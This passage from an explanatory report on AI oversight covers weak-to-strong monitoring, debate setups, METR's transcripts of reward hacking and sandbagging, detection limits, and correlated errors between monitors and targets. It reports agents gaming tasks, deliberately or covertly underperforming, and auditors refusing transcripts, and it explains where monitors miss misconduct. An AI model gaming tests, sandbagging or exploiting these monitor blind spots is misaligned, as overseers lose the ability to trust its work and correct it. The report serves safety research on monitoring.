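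The external auditor doesn't complete a chain either. The formula puts the odds in favour of an auditor that is stronger than the target, but it also assumes that the overseer is trustworthy. Engels and colleagues leave this case out because anyone who already trusts a model stronger than the target doesn't need a weak overseer. A company that buys a stronger auditor still needs separate evidence that the auditor can be trusted.

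Training experiments offer some indirect evidence on chains, although they test whether weak models can teach strong ones rather than monitor them. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters taught larger models from its family, either directly or through models of the sizes in between. Every chain did slightly worse than direct teaching. At 14 billion parameters, for example, the best score through a chain was 76.8%, against 77.7% for direct teaching.

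*Trust Functions* (2026) reports the opposite result for a chain that filtered out unreliable labels. The chain started from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on strategy games to 48.2. Without the filter, the score was 39.1, hardly better than the 38.1 from one direct step. Intermediate models may therefore help only when their mistakes are filtered out before the next model learns from them.

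Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors grow or shrink along the chain. If the overseers come from the same model family, one flaw from their shared training could cause several of them to fail at once.

Even a reliable chain can fail if it has to succeed many times. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failure and a single failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 rounds.

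### An opponent that tries to win

In these games, the target's prompt tells it to beat the overseer, but many misbehaving agents do not try to. For example, the coding agent that read secret files it did not need left the evidence in its transcript. Against such a target, an overseer mainly has to recognise bad conduct, so the gap in capability should matter less than it does in the games.

Training can produce the opposite problem by making the target better at satisfying one judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems. A weaker model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdicts set the reward. The judge's weights stayed fixed. As training continued, rewards rose while the solutions became less accurate and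 the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. An Elo rating based on general ability would not capture this, because the target was adapting to the weaknesses of a single judge.

Adding a critic largely prevented the decline. The same model learned both roles, and the critic received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's performance stayed steady for much longer, and peak accuracy on new problems rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with an automatic checker that has the right answers reached 77.3%.

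The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced, but it also left the critic less room to explain real errors.

### A single scale of ability

The model also assumes that one general score can predict skill at oversight. Chatbot Arena scores measure which answers people prefer rather than how well a model spots misconduct. Engels and colleagues call the scores imperfect and suggest they may partly reflect how well models match human preferences.

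*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether nine language models could notice when a value did not belong in the requested field. At the setting they found hardest, the models fell an average of 39.1 percentage points short of the best possible score. The more capable models did not clearly do better, though with only nine models the study could have missed a moderate effect of capability. A program of about 20 lines achieved the best possible score, and giving the models the procedure to follow reduced their shortfall to 16.2 points. The models' main problem was that they didn't know what to check. In a case like this, a company would gain more by rewriting the observer's instructions than by paying for a stronger observer.

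### Equal access

The Elo model has no separate term for what each side can see. Lim points out that an organisation may have a capable monitor but lack the logs or tool records the monitor needs. The judge has a similar handicap in some of the Debate questions, because it has to decide without reading the article the question is about.

The model can include access as a bonus or penalty in skill points. In the earlier example, with a general gap of 400 and a slope of 0.25, a bonus of 100 points would raise the overseer's chance from 36% to 50%. No known study has measured the size of this bonus. Results for the observer role in Qwen3.6-27B suggest that it could be substantial for an observer with inside access, but a smaller sibling that sees only the transcript would get none.

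### A judge weaker than its advisers

Two stronger models that disagree may help a weak judge find a fault. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, model this with two advisers that give different answers to a question, one of which is right. In a debate, each adviser must defend its original answer to the end. In disagreement resolution, they look for the point that causes their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer after each exchange.

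The discussion can end with both advisers right, both wrong, or still in disagreement. A weak judge almost always accepts an answer that both advisers support. Leaving out rare exceptions, the judge's accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = P(both right) + q × P(still disagree)

Let q be the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two competing answers. A judge with no relevant ability has a q of 0.5. In a debate the advisers never agree, so accuracy equals q. In disagreement resolution, suppose the advisers end up both right in 61% of cases, both wrong in 37% and still divided in 2%. A judge that guesses is then right in 61% + 0.5 × 2% = 62% of cases and a perfect judge in 63%, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the advisers.

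The experiments showed much the same pattern. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and the advisers were two pairs of stronger models. On questions where exactly one adviser was right at first, the judges averaged 19.6% accuracy without help, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. The advisers nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. More capable judges did slightly better with debate than with disagreement resolution.

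But the judge would have done even better by always trusting the stronger adviser, which was right 64.6% of the time on average. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, disagreement resolution also did worse than showing the judge two independent arguments (56.5% compared with 59.3%). With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it did much better than independent arguments (67.6% compared with 54.6%).

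The paper also proves that disagreement resolution beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge, provided the advisers' confidence closely matches how often they are right. The proof uses β, the average squared difference between an adviser's stated confidence in the right answer and the outcome (1 if it chooses that answer, 0 if not). The probability that both advisers end up right is at least 1 − 8β, so β must be below 0.0625 to guarantee more than 50%. The lowest value measured for any type of decision was 0.068, and decisions that ended in a wrong answer had values of 0.41 or more. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the advantage measured in experiments with these advisers.

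When the advisers disagree, the judge's task is easier because it can compare two answers instead of looking for an error without guidance. The judge can also use disagreements to identify which cases need attention. But this works only when the advisers don't make the same mistake, and the experiment excluded questions that both got wrong. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest. Two dishonest advisers could agree on a false answer, and the judge would probably accept it.

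Weak AI judges do not always benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite claims about little-known technologies. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges given no prior opinion, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the debaters' own family, fell from about 85% to 79%, but that drop could be due to chance.

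*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. It tested five pairs of models, each made up of a stronger model and a weaker judge from the same developer. The stronger model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its answer, and a second copy of it acted as a critic. Adding the critic's argument to the solver's defence clearly helped three of the five judges. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism for itself.

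In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated its claims without checking them. For example, when gpt-oss-20b judged gpt-oss-120b, the share of its correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Where criticism helped, one message was enough, and further exchanges added nothing. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before deployment. For a company that wants to show an auditor's objections to a weaker observer, this means measuring whether the auditor recognises bad runs better than the observer does, and whether the observer checks the objections before accepting them.

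## What weaker and stronger monitors catch in tests

The Elo model uses games to estimate how much a gap in ability hurts an overseer. Experimenters can also measure this directly by giving weaker and stronger monitors the same transcripts and counting what each one catches. A company needs to know how much extra ability helps when deciding what to spend on its observer and auditor. In several of these tests, extra ability helped little because the monitors lacked evidence or clear instructions.

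### METR's labelled transcripts

METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors read 2,690 of them and confirmed the labels. Of the transcripts they read, 1,014 were innocent and 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort a test of the model's abilities. METR scored monitors only on these 2,690 transcripts. It estimates that 6% of the unread transcripts, all labelled innocent, are mislabelled.

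The monitors looked for reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a high score by breaking the rules or the spirit of a task. For example, one agent that was supposed to speed up a training script skipped the training and handed in the original model. MALT contains 103 runs like this, in which nobody had told the agents to cheat.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. METR found no severe natural cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in 1,505 runs, for instance by planting a small mistake, refusing on a pretext or imitating a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4 then edited the agent's reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". A monitor that can read such a sentence can easily detect the sandbagging.

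Each monitor read a transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Every monitor received the same prompt, which METR had not tuned. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano ran with reasoning switched off. METR reports detection at a 5% false-alarm rate because its staff can check roughly that share of runs during an evaluation.

GPT-5 was the best monitor. The highest AUROCs were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They report that the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the rerun, gives GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking as 98% and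 a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

| Best detection at a 5% false-alarm rate | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 87% | 78% |
| Hall and Thompson, 2026 | 98% | About 80% |

GPT-5 improved by 11 points on reward hacking between the two tests, and greater ability cannot explain this because the model was the same. The tests may have used different reasoning settings or different transcripts, since METR published only 7,179 of the runs. Chance also plays a part, because with 103 bad runs, a measured rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate of about 79% to 92%. An improvement of this size could easily be mistaken for the effect of a new generation of models.

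Newer models barely improved the detection of sandbagging, raising the rate by only two points over a year of rapid progress. This suggests that a lack of ability was not the main obstacle.

METR's charts show GPT-5 ahead of GPT-5 nano, but its report does not give the size of the gap. More capable monitors caught more of the deliberately difficult cases in *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control*: Claude Opus 4.5 caught 71%, GPT-5 caught 11% and GPT-5 nano caught none. Both GPT-5 models scored so close to zero that these results are a poor guide to the gap between them on ordinary runs.

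The mix of agents in MALT also limits how widely the scores apply. Of the 1,014 innocent runs that people had read, 988 came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while 44 of the reward-hacking runs came from OpenAI's o3. METR therefore set its thresholds almost entirely on Claude's innocent runs. At the same threshold, a monitor could raise more or fewer false alarms on another developer's agent.

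### Why the monitors missed bad runs

Monitors also missed some obvious tampering. In one run, an agent assigned to speed up a program replaced the computer's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The code was in the transcript, with a comment calling it a performance trick. OpenAI's o4-mini scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. The monitor had accepted the agent's own account of its work, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's Hugging Face investigation.

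Monitors also gave most runs a score of 0 or 10, but the operator needs scores in between to choose a threshold. If a monitor gives 8% of innocent runs a 10 and the rest a 0, for example, no threshold can produce a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the operator has to accept 8% or flag nothing. GPT-5 spread its scores better than o4-mini did, which is a practical advantage of the stronger model. METR also tried asking a monitor for several yes-or-no votes and using the share of "yes" votes as the score, but this cost more and worked no better.

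When METR hid the agent's reasoning from the monitor, detection of sandbagging fell, while detection of reward hacking hardly changed. An agent that cheats on a test usually leaves evidence in its code, but one that considers whether to underperform, or imitates a weaker model, may leave evidence only in its reasoning. The reward hacking comparison is weak, though, because few of those runs had visible reasoning to hide.

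Changing the style of the reasoning affected the monitors' performance much less than removing it. METR had a model rewrite the reasoning as a short summary, in vague and clipped phrases, in a mixture of languages, or with irrelevant musings added. The monitors did about as well as before. Awkward text made little difference as long as the important information was still in it.

Other work also finds sandbagging harder to detect. In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT: Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, monitors were good at spotting agents that sabotaged code but worse at spotting agents that deliberately performed below their ability, which could aim for a chosen level of performance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team of auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from innocent ones, and methods that relied only on outputs failed when the model imitated a weaker one.

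Sandbagging now also happens outside staged experiments. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that the OpenAI model did worse work on safety research without saying so. GPT-6 Astra was one of the auditors in the MALT rerun, and auditing another model's transcripts is itself safety work. A company therefore needs more than evidence of ability before it relies on such an auditor.

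### Auditors that refuse

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, two of Anthropic's strongest models, but both refused to label the transcripts. Safeguards against hacking may have caused the refusals, since MALT's tasks include finding passwords and working out how a locked program operates. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the two tests stayed comparable. Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, labeled the transcripts instead.

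General measures of a model's strength do not show how often it will refuse to read a run when used as a monitor. An operator also has to decide how the software should treat a refusal. If it counts as "no alarm", a monitor that refuses to read a fifth of all runs and catches 90% of the bad runs it reads will catch 72% of bad runs overall, assuming it refuses good and bad runs equally often. The figure could be lower, because bad runs contain the most alarming material and may provoke more refusals. Counting each refusal as an alarm avoids these misses but gives people more runs to read.

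### A limit on any monitor that reads one transcript

Some bad runs leave no evidence for a monitor to find. *The Oversight Gap* calculates how well any monitor can do when it sees only a single transcript. In its test case, a customer of a service that stores data for many customers asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The monitor has to decide whether the answer came from another customer's record. The mistake is obvious if the assistant gives the delivery address as "O+", a blood group, but if the wrong address looks as ordinary as the right one, even a perfect reasoner can only guess.

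The paper measures how visible the leaks are with total variation distance, or TV. Any rule for flagging transcripts will flag some share of the bad ones and some share of the innocent ones. TV is the largest difference between those two shares that any rule could achieve. It is 0 when bad and innocent transcripts are statistically identical, and 1 when some rule could separate them perfectly. The limit is:

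balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Let D be the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is (D + 1 − F)/2, which equals 1/2 + (D − F)/2. By definition, no rule can make D − F larger than TV, so balanced accuracy is at most 1/2 + TV/2.

Suppose half of all leaks show a value of the wrong type and the other half look exactly like correct answers. The best rule flags every value of the wrong type and nothing else. It catches 50% of the leaks with no false alarms, so TV is 0.5 and balanced accuracy is (50% + 100%) / 2 = 75%.

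The limit applies to monitors of any ability, and to a pair of monitors that read the same transcript, because their combined verdict depends only on that transcript. If a company's external auditor reads the same transcript as the internal observer, a stronger auditor cannot raise the limit. To raise it, the company needs additional evidence, such as activations, server logs or a second run of the same request.

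Most monitors score below the limit. *The Oversight Gap* divides the difference between a monitor's score and a perfect score into three parts. Let K be the largest difference between D and F that a rule could achieve using only the information available to this kind of monitor.

| Part of the shortfall | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 1/2 − TV/2 | The transcript does not contain the evidence |
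| Unknown | (TV − K)/2 | The evidence is there, but this kind of monitor lacks the knowledge to recognise it |
| Unused | 1/2 + K/2 − balanced accuracy | The monitor could recognise the evidence but does not act on it |

For example, suppose that TV is 0.8, K is 0.6 and a monitor's balanced accuracy is 65%. Of the 35 missing points, 10 are invisible, 10 are unknown and 15 are unused. A stronger monitor might recover the unknown and unused points, but never the invisible ones. Nobody can calculate this breakdown for a real coding agent, because nobody knows the TV of its transcripts. The experimenter could calculate it here by constructing transcripts with a known TV.

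### Nine models and an easy check

The experiment used 40 kinds of personal detail, each with four interchangeable values. In the impossible version, the leaked value came from the same four as the correct one, so TV was 0. All nine models scored close to 50%, the best possible result. In the easy version, the leaked value always belonged to a different kind of detail, so TV was 1. A 20-line program scored 100% on this version, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

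Any language model knows that a blood group is not an address, so the paper attributes the whole shortfall to monitors not using the evidence they had. A separate control tested monitors that lacked the necessary knowledge. The leaked value was always one particular item from the normal list, and general knowledge could not reveal which one. The models averaged 49.8%, whereas a monitor that knew the item would have scored 100%. A more intelligent model would still need to be told the item to do better.

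The instruction that reduced the shortfall in the easy version only told the monitor to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the requested detail. Across the seven models tested with and without it, the instruction raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the shortfall. In the impossible version, the same instruction left the average at chance, as the limit implies.

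The rank correlation between the models' general ability and their shortfall was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so ability could still matter a good deal.

The choice of models and the test format add to the doubt. The nine models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all far behind the best models of late 2026. The software limited each verdict to 40 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. The basic prompt asked only whether the session was safe to release and did not mention misplaced values. A newer model with room to think might work out without being told that it should check the type, and working out what to check is surely part of a model's capability. The paper withdrew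 an earlier claim that the shortfall does not depend on capability. The practical result is firmer. Adding the extra instruction gained about 25 points, while using the best model instead of an average one gained about 9.

### When evidence and instructions are both missing

The same paper then tested whether more evidence would help monitors in the impossible version. Some received the customer's correct value from storage. Others received a second run of the same request, made after the experimenter had changed the other customers' data. If the answer changes between the runs, it must depend on another customer's record. Some monitors also received an explicit rule for comparing the two values.

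| Evidence | Balanced accuracy without the rule | Balanced accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value from storage | 68.2% | 100% |

The tests in the upper two rows used seven or more models, and the storage test used six. When the monitor had only one transcript, the rule told it to imagine the second run and compare it with the first. The imagined value was right 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among four values. The models mostly repeated the value they had just seen, and more reasoning did not make up for the missing transcript.

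More evidence alone was not enough either. Models given the correct answer averaged only 68.2% until they were told to compare it with the assistant's answer. A company that gives its internal observer extra records should therefore also tell it how to use them.

A monitor's instructions can also make it miss leaks. In another test, the leak could appear either in the requested detail or in a passing remark. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of the leaks there but only 1.4% of those in the remark. Monitors told to flag any difference between the runs caught 90.4% of the leaks in the remark, but they also flagged 75.7% of innocent runs because the assistant worded its answers differently each time.

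The remedy also worked unevenly across models and problems. When the experimenter used the same method to detect sycophancy, the average score with two runs and the rule was 83.9%, but models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule than without it, falling from 99% to 89%. GPT-4o-mini, which did very well on leaks, scored no better than chance on sycophancy, so a company cannot assume that a monitor that passes one kind of test will pass another.

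Models also split in a similar way on longer records. With two runs and the rule, five of seven held steady or improved as the conversations grew from 2 to 64 turns. The other two, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, lost up to 39 points. The Qwen model declined despite its size, and its results on short records did not predict the drop.

The experimenter let monitors answer "cannot verify" in cases that nobody could decide for lack of evidence, but they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the innocent runs. Testing these two only on leaks would make the Claude model look far better, although neither had the evidence to tell leaks from innocent runs.

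Even strong models can approve flawed evidence. For the first version of the benchmark, the experimenter wrote 40 pairs of values by hand, and two frontier models certified that the values in every pair were impossible to tell apart. A simple count showed that the leaked value was the larger, higher or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Each pair looked reasonable by itself, so the bias appeared only when all the pairs were compared. Correcting the bias overturned three of the paper's findings.

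### Ten auditors that judged their own plans

Wang (2026) makes a stronger claim against relying on ability in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*. Wang tested ten open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters as auditors by inserting a harmful step into an agent's plan and having the same model review the plan. Wang reports that the strongest planner, R1-Llama-70B, was the worst auditor and let through 97% of the harmful steps, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3-12B let through 16%.

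Those two figures are not quite comparable. Wang divided the wordings of the harmful step into three groups, according to how strongly each one affected the model's activations. The 0.97 is an average over all three groups, and the 0.16 comes from one of them. Averaging the published rates in the same way for every model gives this ranking:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average leak rate |
|---|---|---|
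| R1-Qwen-32B | 32 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 0.78 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 70 | 0.97 |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between size and leak rate is about zero. Without R1-Llama-70B, it is about −0.4, so larger models tended to let less through. Nine models are too few to establish that trend, but the near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model. In same-generation pairs, the larger model was the better auditor for Qwen2.5 but the worse one for Gemma-3.

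Wang suggests that training in reasoning may make a model better at justifying a bad step than at criticising it, but calls the idea preliminary because it rests on two reasoning models. The table contains a third reasoning model, R1-Qwen-32B, which also learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs and had the lowest average leak rate of all.

A more serious problem with the design is that each model audited wordings it had written itself. A better writer may produce a more convincing harmful step and so make its own audit harder. In the Elo model's terms, the target's strength rose along with the overseer's, and the leak rate cannot separate their effects. A fair comparison would give all ten auditors the same wordings. A company can also learn little from the experiment about a weaker observer watching a stronger agent, since target and auditor were always the same model.

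Wang gives no false-alarm rates for the ten auditors. A model that objected to every plan would have a leak rate of 0, so Gemma-3-12B's low leak rate may only mean that it objects more often. Wang did measure false alarms for five commercial models, which wrongly stopped 4 of 250 harmless plans, but none of those models is in the table. *AutoMonitor-Bench* pairs misbehaving samples with innocent ones across its 3,010 cases, so it can measure false alarms as well as misses.

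The paper does not report a planning score for the ten models either, so "strongest planner" is a judgement based on size and training. It also describes the test inconsistently. In the main text, the models rank harmful steps with the attacker's goal shown or hidden, but in the appendix they review plans that contain the steps.

Some apparent leaks may have been verdicts that the software could not read, which have the same effect as refusals. Wang's experiments also had this problem on tasks from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents. The software was supposed to stop a run whenever the reviewing model raised a warning, but harmful steps still succeeded in 47.3% of Grok-4's runs, compared with 2.5% each for GPT-5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang traces most of the difference to Grok-4's hedged reviews, which seldom contained a warning in the expected form.

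The comparison supports testing each candidate auditor before appointing it, because a company that chose R1-Llama-70B for its size would have had almost no protection in this set-up. It does not support a general claim that better planners make worse auditors.

### What extra ability can fix

The best reason to use a stronger monitor is to catch subtle cases. Opus 4.5 caught more than six times as many of the deliberately difficult cases as GPT-5, and in METR's earlier experiments, monitors with longer time horizons also caught more. A small observer will probably miss evidence that is in the transcript but takes several steps of reasoning to recognise.

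Domain knowledge should matter too, although none of these tests varies it by itself. A monitor needs to know about graphics chips to judge whether a program's reported speed is plausible, but not to notice that the agent replaced the clock. A company can put some of this knowledge in the observer's instructions, but only if someone already knows what the observer should look for.

The evidence on long records is more mixed. MALT's monitors read transcripts in chunks, so their scores do not show how well they would follow a plan across a whole transcript. In *The Oversight Gap*, some models failed on long conversations and others were unaffected, regardless of model size. A company should test candidate monitors on records as long as those its agent produces.

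METR's monitors did worse when the test also included other kinds of misconduct, because a monitor looking for reward hacking often flagged sandbagging as well, and vice versa. METR thinks a more specific prompt would help. In an audit described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the automated auditor, working alone, identified only one of three saboteur models because it did not use the evidence available to it. A person found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

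To find out which remedy it needs, a company can rerun its tests on the bad runs its observer missed, changing one thing at a time. It can give the observer a more precise instruction, give it more evidence, or replace it with a stronger model that has the original instruction and evidence. If the observer catches most of those runs with the new instruction alone, an expensive auditor would mainly be making up for a poor prompt. The company also needs to test each change on harmless runs, since an instruction that makes the observer flag runs more readily will increase both detection and false alarms.

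All three changes will fail on some runs, and sandbagging is the most likely example. METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across many tasks, because one weak result may look like an honest mistake while a pattern of them does not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored a sandbagging model's full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

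## How shared training makes a monitor share the target's errors

A monitor may have enough ability, evidence and instruction to catch a bad run and still miss it because its training resembles the target's. Suppose that the company's coding agent writes a login page that attackers can bypass. A smaller sibling might pass the code for any of these reasons:

- It does not recognise the flaw either. This is a shared blind spot.
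- It recognises the flaw but rates it too mildly, because the code resembles its own work or appears to be its own work. This is leniency.
- The agent planted the flaw on purpose, and the sibling acquired the same tendency when the developer trained it on the agent's output. This is an inherited trait.

The remedy depends on why the monitor shares the target's error. A monitor with different knowledge can cover a blind spot, and changing how the monitor receives the code can make it less lenient. For an inherited trait, the monitor needs a separate training history.

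### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. The researchers used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

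The multiple-choice comparison includes only questions that both models got wrong, since two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the actual pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because models with little else in common will still pick the same tempting wrong option.

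Models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Pairs of more accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies.

A monitor's accuracy and its relation to the target can have opposite effects on how often the two share errors. The table applies the published regression coefficients to two pairs. "Strong" means one standard deviation above average accuracy, and "weak" means one below. The weak sibling comes from the same company as the target and, in the Hugging Face data, also has the same architecture.

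| Pair | Predicted agreement when both are wrong, Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong target and weak sibling | 52% | 60% |
| Strong target and strong auditor from another company | 45% | 74% |

The same-family model is the worse choice on one leaderboard and the better choice on the other. These are rough estimates, because the calculation leaves out other factors in the Hugging Face regression, such as size. They also cover only the questions that both models get wrong, and a weak model gets more questions wrong.

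Models from different companies can also be closely related. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### A weak judge and a stronger target

Kim and colleagues then used each model in turn as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

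A weak observer judging a stronger target should therefore both flag right answers and miss wrong ones. Suppose the target answers 100 four-option questions and gets 80 right. The observer correctly answers 55 of those 80 and 5 of the 20 that the target got wrong. It flags the target's other 25 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 31%. Both models are wrong on 15 questions. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of these, the observer misses 9 of the target's 20 mistakes, for a detection rate of 55%. If they chose the same wrong option only as often as chance predicts, the observer would miss 5 mistakes and its detection rate would be 75%.

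In this example, the observer estimates the target's accuracy at 64% when it is 80%. A company that looked only at the overall score might think its observer was too strict, even though it misses almost half of the target's mistakes.

This reasoning applies when the monitor has to work out the right answer itself, as it might when checking a calculation or difficult code. It applies much less to open cheating, such as deleting a failing test.

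### Why another family may not be enough

An auditor from another developer shares less of the target's training, but its judgments are still not fully independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

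All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here, k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes, and two judges with the same correlation would count as about 1.4. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%.

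Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so a "wrong" verdict sometimes meant only that the model sided with a large minority. However, this disagreement explained only a small part of the shortfall. The correlation also ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of models, and a company can measure it for its own candidates.

Different kinds of judge also made correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster models for grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they could reason at length. Shared training is one possible cause. Others the paper lists include criteria that leave conventions unstated and judges that read the criteria too literally, and its data cannot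 distinguish among these causes. If the criteria cause the errors, any pair of monitors will make the same mistakes until the company rewrites the criteria.

### A measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models are in their answers:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

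Observed agreement is how often the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is how often they would do so if they were unrelated and each kept its own accuracy. For questions with n options and models with accuracies a and b, it is:

expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (n − 1)

The first part is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both happen to choose the same wrong option. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

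Suppose two models answer ten four-option questions and each gets seven right. Both are right on six questions, each is right alone on one, and both are wrong on two. Expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they choose the same wrong option both times, observed agreement is 0.8 and similarity is 0.28 / 0.48, or 0.58. If they choose different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.6 and similarity is 0.17. An older measure, which records only whether each model was right or wrong, would give the same score in both cases.

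The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to the options, rather than their final choices. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their observed agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The accuracies a and b become the average probability that each model gives to the right option.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to compare nine judges with 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice, to measure similarity, and once in its own words. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of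 Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

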